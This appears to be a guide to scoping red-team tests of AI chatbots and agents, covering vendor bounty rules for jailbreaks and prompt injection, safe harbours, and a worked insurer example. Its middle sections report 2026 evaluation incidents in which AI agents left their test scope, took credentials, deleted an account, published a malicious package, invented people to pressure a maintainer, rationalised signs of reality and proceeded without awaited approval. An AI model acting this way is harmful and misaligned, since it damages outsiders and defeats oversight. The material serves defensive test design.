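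Anthropic's May 2026 rules limit its security bounty to infrastructure and code. The company pays for universal jailbreaks through a separate programme, described in its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. According to *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, Google has put security faults and abuse of its AI products under one set of rules. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* offers $250 to $30,000 for faults that affect customers' security.

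| Bounty | Harmful content and jailbreaks | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Refused; a web form takes reports | Only with a verifiable security effect |
| OpenAI, safety | Jailbreaks refused; occasional private campaigns cover some | Accepted if a third party's text hijacks a user's agent at least half the time |
| Anthropic, security | Refused; an email address takes reports | No separate rule |
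| Anthropic, model safety | Universal jailbreaks only | Not the subject of this bounty |
| Google, AI products | Refused; Google has another route for reports | Unclear from public summaries |
| Microsoft, Copilot | No award; the security team's portal takes reports | Accepted if it affects the security of someone other than the attacker |

The entry for Google is unclear. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injections among the exclusions but calls them content-related issues, so Google might still pay for an injection that steals data.

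Whether Microsoft pays a bounty depends on who is harmed. If an outsider's text makes an AI system reveal another user's data, Microsoft rates the fault critical when the attack needs no click, as in EchoLeak, and important when the victim has to do something. If a user only tricks Copilot into writing nonsense on her own screen, Microsoft won't pay. The dealer can't copy this rule unchanged, because a customer who gets the chatbot to confirm a discount affects no other user but may cost the dealer money.

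OpenAI's 50% threshold makes reports easier to check, but it is a poor measure of danger. An attack that works 10% of the time would not qualify, yet a thief who tried it on 50 customers' agents could expect to succeed with five.

The payments also influence what hunters look for. For a high-quality report of a critical fault, Microsoft normally pays $30,000 for code injection and $8,000 for "inference manipulation", the category that includes prompt injection. A hunter who needs the money has a reason to try code injection first, so a short list of paid prompt injections would be weak evidence that a product resists them.

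### Why companies refuse reports

An exclusion can mean that a test is forbidden or only that the company won't pay for it. Anthropic forbids denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working. OpenAI pays nothing for jailbreaks in its security bounty, but its legal protection covers people who research them within its policy. The dealer's scope should distinguish forbidden tests from unpaid ones, because testers who happen to find an unpaid kind of fault should still report it.

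The next table groups the exclusions by reason. Companies don't always give their reasons, so some placements are inferences.

| Reason | Model level | System level | Socio-technical level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another owner has to give permission | Flaws in OpenAI's model found through Microsoft's Copilot | Services connected to an OpenAI agent, where their terms forbid the test | Other people's accounts |
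| Danger to users or the service | No clear example | Denial-of-service attacks | Phishing of Anthropic's staff |
| Another channel exists | Jailbreaks and harmful content | Access faults sent to OpenAI's safety bounty instead of its security bounty | Unfair treatment of a group of users, which Microsoft handles as a content issue |
| The company does not regard it as a flaw | A model pretending to run code | Extraction of Microsoft's system instructions | Harm that needs extensive or unlikely user actions |
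| The company already knows, or has too many reports | No clear example | Ways round the approval prompt in Anthropic's Claude Code | No clear example |

OpenAI says model safety issues do not fit a bug bounty well because they are not separate bugs that engineers can fix directly, and addressing them often takes substantial research. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) adds that AI vulnerabilities are harder to classify, report and repair because they often exploit probabilistic systems and fall outside traditional threat models. These are good reasons not to pay for every jailbreak, since many people could claim rewards for different wordings of the same trick.

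It is a weaker argument against paying for any jailbreaks at all. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got the model to answer all five of its biological safety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. The only target was GPT-5.5 in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. A company can pay for a jailbreak if it defines the failure narrowly enough. The dealer could set its testers a similar task, such as finding one message that gets an unauthorised discount on five different cars.

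Refusing to count leaked system instructions as a flaw is more debatable. Microsoft, for example, would decline a report that Copilot can be made to print its system instructions, because it doesn't consider extracting them a vulnerability. Yet Microsoft's own red team used what agents disclosed about their tools and design in many of its most damaging attacks.

Both positions make sense. The leak helps an attacker find a weak tool, but the attacker can do damage because the tool lacks access control. The dealer can exclude this kind of leak if its instructions contain no secrets and no permission depends on them. If the instructions include the lowest price a clerk may accept, the leak itself is a failure.

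Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, has a mode in which it edits files without asking the user each time. It can then change every file in the current folder, and other software on the computer may run some of those files. Anthropic refuses reports of this behaviour and has published its reasons: it holds the user who turned the mode on responsible and does not consider the behaviour a vulnerability. That is reasonable if the user understood the consequences, but less so if an employer turned the mode on for staff who had never heard of it.

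In a short bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot in February and March 2026, Microsoft similarly excluded faults in agents that users had built insecurely. If the dealer had built such an agent and given it too many permissions, participants would have had no financial reason to find the fault. The owner of an application may therefore be left with the risks that its suppliers exclude, and should consider each one for its own scope.

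Anthropic and OpenAI exclude hallucinations, which are false statements that a model invents, from their bug bounties, and Microsoft excluded inaccurate content from its own. A hunter who found an error like the refund advice that led to Air Canada losing its case would have earned nothing from any of the three, though the dealer could still have to compensate a customer.

Some exclusions limit how many reports a company has to review. Anthropic is preparing a broader fix for bypasses of Claude Code's approval prompt, and warns that it will probably close new reports as duplicates if that fix covers them. Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty after invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed its reviewers (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Attackers can still exploit a known fault until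 somebody fixes it, so the dealer's testers can skip one as long as their report lists it as unfixed.

### Permission from each owner

The dealer can authorise attacks only on what it controls. The AI company, the cloud host and every connected service have their own terms, and permission from one doesn't cover the others.

As of March 2025, Google's general bounty rules don't authorise anyone to test applications that belong to Google Cloud customers, but those customers can authorise penetration tests of their own applications. So if the dealer's chatbot runs on Google Cloud, testers need the dealer's permission to attack it. That permission doesn't cover Google's servers or other customers' applications on the same service.

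OpenAI accepts reports about MCP, the standard that connects agents to tools, but testers have to obey the terms of every third party involved. If the dealer's booking tool writes to an outside company's calendar, the testers need to check that company's terms before sending it a thousand false appointments. If a vulnerability affects several AI services, Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks the person who finds it to report it to each affected organisation separately.

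A supplier's bug bounty is a poor substitute for permission to run a commissioned test. Anthropic requires bounty hunters to create accounts with an email address from HackerOne, the platform that runs the bounty, and to put their HackerOne name in a header on each request. The dealer's ordinary business account would not meet these conditions, and the bounty excludes jailbreaks anyway. The dealer should ask its AI company for written permission that covers the accounts, dates, kinds of prompts and expected volume.

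Bounty rules can conflict with the dealer's contract. Anthropic asks bounty hunters not to reveal a vulnerability to any third party before it gives written confirmation. If the dealer's testers submitted a vulnerability through the bounty, the dealer might count as a third party, and the testers might not be allowed to tell it what it had paid them to find. The contract should require the testers to tell the dealer first, and it should specify who reports to the supplier.

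OpenAI's rules require a hunter who comes across other people's data to stop, report the fault immediately and delete all copies, which can leave the hunter without evidence. The dealer's testers can avoid this by planting dummy customer records and trying to retrieve those.

The scope should also record the date of each supplier's terms. Microsoft lists 15 revisions of its Copilot rules from the bounty's launch in October 2023 to April 2026. Some only updated links, but others changed which products and faults qualified.

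### What a safe harbour protects

A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against people who test its systems in good faith and follow its rules. Without one, an outsider who reports a serious fault might have to admit that they broke the company's terms to find it.

Anthropic promises not to pursue legal action over research that it judges to be in good faith and within its policy. Anthropic alone decides what counts as good faith, so the promise gives researchers less certainty than it appears to. Researchers also may not demand payment as a condition of reporting a vulnerability or threaten to publish it irresponsibly. OpenAI's safe harbour explicitly includes research on model issues. Anthropic's policy is less clear about jailbreaks, because it covers research on "vulnerabilities" but excludes jailbreaks from the bounty.

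Anthropic's policy also doesn't mention account closures. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and co-authors proposed that AI companies protect good-faith safety research from account suspensions as well as lawsuits. A closed account is probably a more immediate worry for the dealer's testers than a lawsuit. Closing an account they share with the live chatbot would also take the chatbot down, so they should use a separate one even if the AI company has agreed to the test.

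A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it. Anthropic's promise would not stop the calendar company from suing, and it gives the testers no right to read a customer's finance file. Safe harbours are most useful to independent researchers, who have no contract with the company that offers one. The dealer's testers need a signed authorisation from the dealer and permission from each supplier whose systems they will attack.

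### Recording what an exclusion leaves untested

An exclusion is sound if the scope records the reason for it, the person who answers for it and the risk that remains untested. That person should be someone with the authority to accept the risk, and usually not one of the testers. The dealer's entries might look like this:

| Exclusion | Reason | Who answers for it | Risk left untested |
|---|---|---|---|
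| Overloading the rented model | Other customers share the service | Dealer's IT manager | How the AI company's service behaves under an attack |
| Attacks on the outside calendar service | The dealer can't authorise them | Dealer's sales manager | A fault there could expose customers' appointments |
| Phishing the sales clerks | No time within the two weeks | Dealer's general manager | A thief could obtain a clerk's login |
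| Extracting the standing instructions | They contain no secrets and no permission depends on them | Chatbot's lead developer | A later edit could add a secret |

Testers can often check what's in the last column with a simpler test. They can't overload the AI company's service, but they can disconnect the model in the staging copy and see whether the chatbot shows a sensible message or confirms bookings that don't exist. They can also give one tester a clerk's login to find out how much a successful phishing attack would expose, without deceiving any clerks.

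Writing the entries separately also reveals exclusions that are too broad. In the dealer's chatbot, the rule "Third-party components are out of scope" could exclude the model, the hosted document index, the content filter and the calendar. The dealer would have to describe the untested risk for each of them, and would probably notice that little was left to test except its own web page.

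## How test boundaries failed in the 2026 evaluation incidents

An exclusion protects outsiders only if the testers know about it and something enforces it. A human tester who reaches a third party's server by mistake will usually notice and call the client. But security firms now also use AI agents as testers, and an agent can continue all night unsupervised. In 2026, agents that were supposed to attack simulated targets attacked real people and companies instead.

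In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its test records and found that its models had also reached real companies' systems, though without having to break out of a test environment.

### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes tests in an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside security company. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to find hidden information, the flag. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet. The prompts also set no limit on where to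 look for the flag.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from a single run in January that its first search had missed.

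| Model | How the run left the exercise | Harm to outsiders | Conduct of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target | Took credentials, reached several hundred rows of live data and deleted a user account | Wrote that the system was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Published a harmful software package in a public registry | 15 outside systems ran the package; the model got into one security company's database | Explained away signs that the internet was real and continued |
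| Internal research model (one run) | Lost its target and scanned about 9,000 others | Broke into one company's application | Recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (one run) | Made its own target unreachable and looked elsewhere | Changed an outside system's settings and read one person's private information | Tried to give up eight times, but treated the outside machines as part of the exercise |

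Anthropic considers the data taken in the Opus 4.7 runs the most serious harm of the first three incidents. The 15 systems in the Mythos 5 incident probably all belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. The registry removed the package within an hour.

Anthropic started its review on 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations that day. It had identified the three incidents by 24 July, and on 27 July it contacted Irregular and the affected organisations. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed anything. The earliest of these incidents dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic didn't find the January incident until August, when it was collecting records for an outside review. It then widened its search to about 481 million records and found no other case as severe.

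Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this rate isn't the chance that an agent will leave its boundary. The incidents tended to start when a run combined an open connection with a target the model couldn't reach, and nobody has published how many of the runs had both. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler also cautions that two companies' disclosures within nine days do not establish an industry pattern.

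Anthropic's newest model at the time stopped by itself, which gave the company some comfort in July but now looks more like luck. When researchers reran the research model from the point where it had stopped, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

Anthropic also withdrew its early view that the incidents were mainly operational failures, and now blames the models' recklessness and biased reasoning as well. One experiment shows the bias. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had received during its run, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly done so for about 1% during the run. A client therefore can't rely on the agent to decide whether a target is real.

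### Why the boundary failed

Several separate faults had to coincide, and each calls for a different repair.

Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the internet connection, but the public accounts don't explain what each thought the other had arranged. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* reports Irregular saying that its own investigation was continuing. Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code* relays a longer statement, in which Irregular called for more carefully controlled test environments and promised a white paper. So far the detailed account comes from Anthropic, the client. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate for an initial eight weeks, with access to Anthropic's records and staff, but does not appear to have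 published its findings yet.

The second fault was the fictional company's name. In the Opus 4.7 runs, it nearly matched the name of a real company with a working website. Testers can easily avoid this by searching for an invented name before using it, and by using domain endings such as .example and .test, which Internet standards reserve so that no company can register them.

Nobody had verified the isolation. Before the first run, a tester could have tried to reach an outside address from every machine in the environment. Checking only the research model's own machine would have missed the escape route, because the model had no direct outside connection and got out through the target machines, which had one.

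Nobody read the logs in time either, although the runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, long enough for a person to step in. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it generally reviewed only a sample of such logs, after the fact, and that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

In at least two of the incidents, the model also had no target left to attack, a situation in which a human tester would have called someone. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for abandoning the task didn't work.

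### Would a clear scope have been enough?

In July, Anthropic thought the models would probably not have gone onto the internet at all if the prompt had clearly explained what was in scope. Its later experiments partly support this. Researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run from points close to harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read. It stopped in 55% when one turn of its own work came after the reminder, and in 40% when three turns did. It never stopped without a reminder.

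A clear scope at the start might have prevented the model's bad plan, but the replays don't test this because they began after the model had committed to it. The Mythos 5 run had almost 1,900 actions, though, and an instruction that loses more than half its effect in three turns is a poor safeguard for a run that long.

For Opus 4.7, evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, because the model assumed the company had agreed to take part. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the rate of any contact with the system from about 69% to 23%, and a note from the operator prohibiting access cut it to zero. The dealer's prompt should therefore tell an agent which systems it may touch and forbid all others. "You have no internet access" only describes the environment, and if the description is wrong, it gives the agent a reason to treat everything it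 finds as part of the test.

### The UK institute's test with an open connection

AISI had a similar failure in the same month, although it had connected its agents to the internet on purpose. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, it was comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs across seven models. It gave the agents internet access because they needed to download tools and because it wanted them to have what a capable human attacker would have. It had also disabled the developers' cyber classifiers.

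In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Most were part of one sustained effort by Mythos 5 to get harmful code into a public software project. It invented people to press the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because someone was alert.

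| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Nine of the 43 runs is about 21%, but this isn't a reliable rate for Mythos 5 because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages and working accounts for other agents, and later agents found and used them.

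AISI had not told the agents to use the internet only for downloads or to leave real people alone. It writes that models trained to behave well had not clearly needed such instructions before. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going outside the scope. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, since agents misbehaved in other runs where they had everything they needed.

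On 28 July, general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine, and within an hour AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. But the behaviour had started three days earlier, on 25 July, and monitoring designed for the evaluation might have caught it then.

AISI also tested for this kind of behaviour in simulations, without exposing anyone to it. On 28 September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that other people install.

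Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports, citing OpenAI's system card, that Astra sometimes asked for permission and then continued without a human's answer. If the dealer's rules of engagement require approval for a step, the software has to block that step until a person approves it.

### Controls for the dealer's test

The incidents suggest six controls for the dealer's security firm to use if it lets an AI agent attack the staging copy of the chatbot overnight. Some matter just as much for human testers, while others replace precautions that people take without being told.

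| Control | Software agents | Human testers |
|---|---|---|
| Network that reaches only listed targets | Essential | Useful against mistakes; the contract does most of the work |
| Checks before the start | Every route out, whether the task is solvable, and the abort command | Addresses, accounts and owners' permission |
| Live monitoring | Software that can block an action and end the run | Logs and a daily call, with closer watch on live systems |
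| Named person who can stop the test | On duty whenever an agent is running | Reachable during working hours |
| Stop conditions | In the prompt and enforced by software | In the rules of engagement |
| Notice to third parties | Required | Required |

The list of allowed targets should come from the scope, and the network should block everything else. For the dealer, the list might contain the staging copy, the AI company's API and one outside mailbox that the testers own, so they can see whether data gets out. Testers can copy in the tools an agent needs beforehand, which removes AISI's reason for an open connection. The same limits have to apply to the staging copy, because if its booking tool can still write to the real calendar service, the agent can reach that service through the chatbot.

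Before every run, someone should try to reach a forbidden address from each machine and confirm that the attempt fails. Anthropic now asks its test partners to verify the isolation before each evaluation and to let the model look for ways out first, under close supervision and without internet access. It also asks them to confirm that the task can be solved. In an attack on a real product, nobody knows beforehand whether a way in exists, so whoever sets the task can't promise the agent a solution, but can accept "no way in found" as a result and tell the agent so.

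Live monitoring needs the list of targets too, because an attack on an approved target looks much like an attack on a third party. Anthropic tried its existing monitors on the incident records. One, instructed to permit normal capture-the-flag activity, would have blocked only 7% of the research model's actions. Another flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about half. The dealer's monitor should judge an agent by the addresses it contacts and the commands it sends, and give little weight to its explanations.

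The scope should name a person who can end the test without asking anyone, and a deputy for nights. That person needs a switch that cuts the network connection and disables the test accounts, since an agent may not obey a message to stop, and should try it before the first run. Authority to stop the test shouldn't belong only to the firm's project manager, who has a deadline to meet.

The stop conditions can be short. Testing ends, or pauses until the named person has looked, if:

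- the agent or tester reaches a system that isn't on the list, or can't tell who owns one;
- real customer data appears where there should be only dummy records;
- the target stops responding;
- the monitor or the log stops working.

People can apply these with some judgement, but an agent also needs a way to stop itself. In another of Anthropic's replays, researchers told the research model that it could end the task without penalty if it had a valid reason. It then gave up every time within four turns of finding that its target had gone. This result covers only one model in one situation, but an abort command is easy to provide, though the January incident shows that it has to work.

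The rules for notifying outsiders are the same for both kinds of tester, because a company whose data has leaked needs to know regardless of who took it. The scope should list a contact for every supplier and say who calls a company that isn't on any list. Anthropic took three days, over a weekend, to tell those affected after it identified the incidents. Twenty-four hours would be a reasonable limit for the dealer, since stolen credentials stay useful until their owner changes them. The testers should tell the affected company what they reached and when, keep the logs, and help remove anything the agent left behind. AISI did this with GitHub, the code-sharing platform its agents had used, and GitHub users who had dealt with the agents were also told.

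### What isolation costs in realism

Tight isolation can make a test less informative. Real attackers can look things up and download tools, so an agent without internet access may fail where they would succeed, leading the client to underestimate the danger. AISI had accepted the risk of an open internet connection for this reason, but concedes that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. Anthropic also wants a wider discussion of how to weigh realism against risk.

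A simulated internet only partly solves the problem. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 situation in simulation, the model took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%, but only after writing that the environment was fake. They were right, so it's hard to know what they would do to a real company. A convincing simulation is also expensive to build.

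Still, the objection is strongest for tests of what a model can do at its best, and the dealer only wants to know whether one customer can get another's finance file. To test that, an agent needs the chatbot, the upload page, two test accounts and somewhere to send the file, but not the rest of the internet. The staging copy is less realistic where it uses a stand-in for an outside service, such as a pretend calendar that accepts bookings the real one would reject. With the calendar company's permission, a human tester can check those few steps on the real service in an afternoon.

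Under EU law, large financial firms let testers attack their live systems while a control team stands ready to suspend the attack. That arrangement relies on testers who understand whose systems they are in and who answer when the control team calls. AISI now requires its staff to justify each time they give an agent internet access, and it is building network controls that can grant partial access. The dealer could adopt the same rule. The firm would request each additional address in writing, with a reason, and the named person would add it to the list or refuse.

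## A worked scope for an insurer's claims assistant

The rules for an overnight agent would fill about a page of a scope document. The rest of the document is easiest to follow in a complete example. This section uses an insurer instead of the car dealer because the insurer's assistant has more parts.

The insurer, its staff, its figures and its test results are fictional. It sells home and motor insurance in Belgium, in Dutch and French. Its claims assistant answers policyholders' questions, searches their policy documents and reads files they upload, such as a plumber's invoice. The assistant can open a claim but not pay it. It runs on a model that the insurer rents from an AI company.

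Real insurers are building similar products. The EU's insurance authority, EIOPA (2026), surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries, and 36% reported developing customer-facing applications such as chatbots, most of them still proofs of concept. Inaccurate output was the risk insurers named most often, and they relied heavily on outside suppliers.

### From a vague request to testable questions

The head of claims asks a security firm to "red-team our AI assistant before the launch in March". The firm could spend an afternoon sending known jailbreaks to the model and call that a red-team test. OWASP has published criteria to help buyers tell meaningful tests from such "jailbreak-only" offers. The insurer can best protect itself by writing down what it wants to learn from the test.

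The firm borrows the scope's layout from the much heavier tests that EU law requires of some large financial companies. DNB's *TIBER-EU Scope Specification Document Format* (2026), a template from the Dutch central bank, begins with a summary and then covers the critical functions, the systems that support them and the flags, or testers' objectives. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Scope Specification Document Guidance* (2025) uses the same order, which means the head of claims has to decide what must not go wrong before anyone discusses systems. But flags describe an attacker's success, so the firm adds questions about honest policyholders.

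The threat model comes next. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* gives a sample for a company assistant that can read and send emails, with columns for the assistant's privileges, the people involved, the weakness, the consequences and a possible defence. The insurer uses a shorter version with four people, two of whom mean no harm.

| Person | What this person can do | Weakness to look for | Possible harm |
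|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest policyholder | Log in, ask questions, upload files | The search returns another household's documents | A stranger reads about a burglary or an accident |
| Dishonest repair company | Write an invoice that a policyholder later uploads | The assistant obeys text in the invoice | A false entry in a claim |
| Policyholder with a flooded kitchen | Ask ordinary questions in a hurry | The assistant misstates the cover or the deadline | She pays for repairs herself or reports too late |
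| Claims handler with a full inbox | Accept or correct claims that the assistant opened | Trust in a tidy summary | A wrong claim goes through |

The parties then turn the threat model into eight questions.

| Level | Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Does the rented model obey instructions in a document that it should only read? | A rate |
| Model | Does it misstate a policy rule even with the right passage in its prompt? | A rate |
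| Model | Does it make more mistakes in French than in Dutch? | Two rates |
| System | Can one policyholder get any part of another household's policy or claim? | One success |
| System | Can text in an uploaded file change a claim? | One success |
| System | Can the assistant open a claim without the policyholder's confirmation, or do anything else to a claim? | One success |
| Socio-technical | Do policyholders who use the assistant know whether they are covered and what to do next? | A comparison with people who read the policy |
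| Socio-technical | Do claims handlers notice wrong details in claims that the assistant opened? | A rate |

### Components and access

| Component | Owner | Level | Testers' access | In or out | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat page and login | Insurer | System | Test accounts | In | Policyholders and most attackers start here |
| Rented model | AI company | Model | Ordinary programming access to the same version | In, within the company's terms | The insurer is responsible for the answers |
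| Standing instructions | Insurer | System | Full text | In | They limit what the assistant may promise |
| Document search and index | Insurer, on a cloud host's servers | System | Search results and permission rules | In, except the host's servers | One household's papers could reach another |
| Upload service | Software supplier | System | Uploads and the text that the service extracts | In, with the supplier's written consent | Outsiders' text enters here |
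| Filters | AI company | System | Settings and scores | In, within the company's terms | A clean result may depend on them |
| Claims tool | Insurer | System | Code and permissions | In | It is the assistant's only way to act |
| Logs | Insurer | System | Staging logs | In | They contain private conversations |
| Payment system | Insurer | System | None | Out | The assistant has no connection to it, which testers confirm from the network settings |
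| Policyholders | None | Socio-technical | 60 paid volunteers | In | They act on the answers |
| Claims handlers | Insurer employs them | Socio-technical | 12 volunteers | In | They are the last check on a claim |

The Actuarial Association of Europe notes, in a comment on EIOPA's guidance, that insurers remain responsible for AI systems they buy from outside, and that EIOPA suggests due diligence and contract clauses for such systems (AAE, 2025). This is a reason to keep the model in scope, even though the insurer might want to leave it out because another company made it.

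The guidance is an Opinion that EIOPA (2025) addressed to national supervisors to clarify how existing insurance law applies to AI. AAE lists the Opinion's six control areas, which include accuracy and cybersecurity, human oversight, and record-keeping. A red-team test can produce evidence on accuracy, cybersecurity and human oversight, but very little on whether the insurer keeps proper records.

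The insurer's lawyer writes the legal clause. The insurer will probably be the assistant's provider under the EU AI Act. According to Funds Europe, the Act classes AI for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance as high-risk. An assistant that opens home and motor claims does neither, so it probably isn't high-risk under that category. The lawyer will review this if the insurer adds health policies or lets the assistant calculate premiums.

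The testers get grey-box access, which here means inside knowledge of the insurer's software and only ordinary access to the rented model. OWASP recommends considering this approach for applications that are deeply integrated into a business, because black-box testing doesn't suit all of them. The testers receive:

- a diagram of the software and every outside address it contacts;
- the standing instructions, and the claims tool's description, code and permissions;
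- the code of the permission check behind the document search;
- four policyholder accounts in two invented households, and one claims handler's account;
- a separate key for the rented model;
- the filters' settings and their scores for each test message;
- staging logs that show every retrieved passage and every call to the claims tool;
- 200 dummy policies and 300 dummy claims, each with a unique marker that makes a leak easy to recognise;
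- an answer key with 60 rules on cover, costs and deadlines, in both languages;
- last year's complaints about wrong advice, without names;
- the AI company's system card for this model version, and reports from earlier tests.

The testers do not receive the model's weights, a version without safeguards, real customer records or administrator rights. If an attack depends on inside information, they try it again from an ordinary policyholder account and report both results.

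### How to spend 45 tester-days

| Level | Task | Tester-days |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Policy questions to the model without the search or the filters | 3 |
| Model | Jailbreaks and instructions hidden in documents | 4 |
| Model | Comparison of Dutch and French | 2 |
| System | Document search and permissions | 6 |
| System | Upload route | 6 |
| System | Claims tool | 4 |
| System | Filters, logs and outside addresses | 2 |
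| System | Automated questions | 3 |
| Socio-technical | Study with policyholders | 5 |
| Socio-technical | Exercise with claims handlers | 4 |
| Reporting and retest | Report | 3 |
| Reporting and retest | Retest | 3 |

The testers will spend 9 tester-days on the model, 21 on the system, 9 on people and procedures, and 6 on reporting and the retest. Three testers work from 11 to 27 January 2027, which is 13 working days, or 39 tester-days. The insurer then has ten working days for repairs, and the testers return on 11 and 12 February for the last six tester-days. The testers report each confirmed fault within one working day, so that the developers can start repairs before the final report is ready.

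The insurer keeps the staging copy unchanged until 27 January. Attack results expire on 12 August 2027, or earlier if the insurer changes the model, instructions, document sources or tools.

The system gets 21 days, almost half the time, because the worst outcomes pass through software that the insurer can mostly repair itself. OWASP cites a 2024 Black Hat presentation in which researchers showed ways to extract data from Microsoft's Copilot. Most of these exploited weak search permissions rather than the model. This example is a good reason to spend six days on permissions, but it can't show that 21 days is the right number for the system, and nobody has published a comparison of different splits.

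Nine days of model testing are enough to learn how the model treats the insurer's policies and uploads, but far too few for a general assessment, and the model's maker has already done much more of that work. The testers start with the model because, as OWASP suggests, they can reuse successful attacks as test cases for the whole system. Majumdar and colleagues argue that system findings should also inform model testing. For example, testers who find a weak upload filter learn which model attacks matter most. The lead tester may therefore move up to three tester-days between model and system testing after the first week.

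The days budgeted for work with people can't be moved to other tests, because an interesting software fault in the second week would probably use them up. Microsoft suggests in its planning guide that testers of ordinary use may need less time than testers who play attackers, which fits a budget of 9 days for the first and 21 for the second. One of the three testers is a user researcher, who spends 9 days on the two studies and 4 more writing realistic questions for the other tests.

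Nine days still limit what the studies can show. In the first study, 30 people use the assistant and 30 read the printed policy, and everyone answers the same question about a damaged kitchen. The assistant fails if its group gives at least eight fewer correct answers than the other group. If both groups were equally likely to answer correctly, chance would produce a gap that large at most about 3% of the time. The study would detect a drop in the share of correct answers from 85% with the printed policy to 50% with the assistant about four times in five, but a drop from 65% to 50% only about one time in five.

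In the second study, each of the 12 claims handlers checks 20 claims, four of which have a wrong detail. That gives 48 chances to catch an error. All 72 participants know they are in a test, and an outside ethics reviewer has to approve both studies before 11 January.

If the assistant could pay claims, the threat model would also need to include policyholders who invent or exaggerate damage to get money. A policyholder with a forged photo of a flooded kitchen would be trying to fool the assistant directly, without a claims handler in between. In its response to EIOPA's consultation, AAE (2025) warned that systems involved in settling non-life claims may have life-altering financial consequences for policyholders, and named generative AI in claims fraud detection as an issue for EIOPA to consider.

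The insurer should buy 12 more tester-days for this version, for a total of 57 over 19 working days. Testers would spend eight of them on the system, trying to change the bank account, exceed the payment limit or split one large payment into several small ones. Three would go to a study of the employees who approve payments, and one to the retest. The payment system would move into scope, with dummy accounts only. If the insurer can't afford the extra days, it should launch with payments switched off, because taking 12 days from the other tests would leave gaps in the testing of a riskier product.

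### Ten hours of automated questions

Microsoft advises teams to finish a first round of manual testing before they start systematic measurement, so the script runs in the second week. It performs six kinds of task in both Dutch and French, which gives 12 scenarios. Four are questions about whether the policy covers some damage, what share of the cost the policyholder pays, when the claim is due, and how an existing claim is going. The other two are opening a claim and uploading an invoice that contains a harmless planted instruction.

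The script makes 299 attempts per scenario, enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure if each has an independent 1% chance of failing. Each attempt is worded differently and takes five requests: start a conversation, select a policy or upload a file, ask the question, ask a follow-up and fetch the log entry.

- 12 scenarios × 299 attempts = 3,588 attempts
- 3,588 attempts × 5 requests = 17,940 requests
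- 17,940 requests × 2 seconds = 35,880 seconds, or about ten hours

Several conversations run at once, so a slow answer doesn't hold up the next request. The run takes five hours a day for two working days, with a tester present. The assistant may call the rented model more than once per message, so the insurer's agreement with the AI company has to state both the number of requests and the expected number of model calls.

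Reading every attempt for one minute would take 60 hours, and the budget for the automated questions is three tester-days. An AI grader therefore compares the answers with the answer key. OWASP warns that people have to check such labels for false positives and false negatives. A claims expert from outside the project reads every answer the grader marks as wrong and a random sample of 100 others. The testers also mix in 50 answers that they know are wrong. If the grader catches only 40 of them, it misses about a fifth of all errors, and a scenario in which it finds no errors rules out a failure rate of 1.25% instead of 1%.

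If the grader is perfect and all 3,588 attempts are clean, the insurer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1% for any one scenario it picked in advance. The limit is weaker for all 12 scenarios together, because each scenario adds a chance of error. A cautious correction divides the 5% risk of error by 12, which raises the limit to about 1.8% for each scenario. Lowering it to 1% again would take 546 attempts per scenario and about 18 hours.

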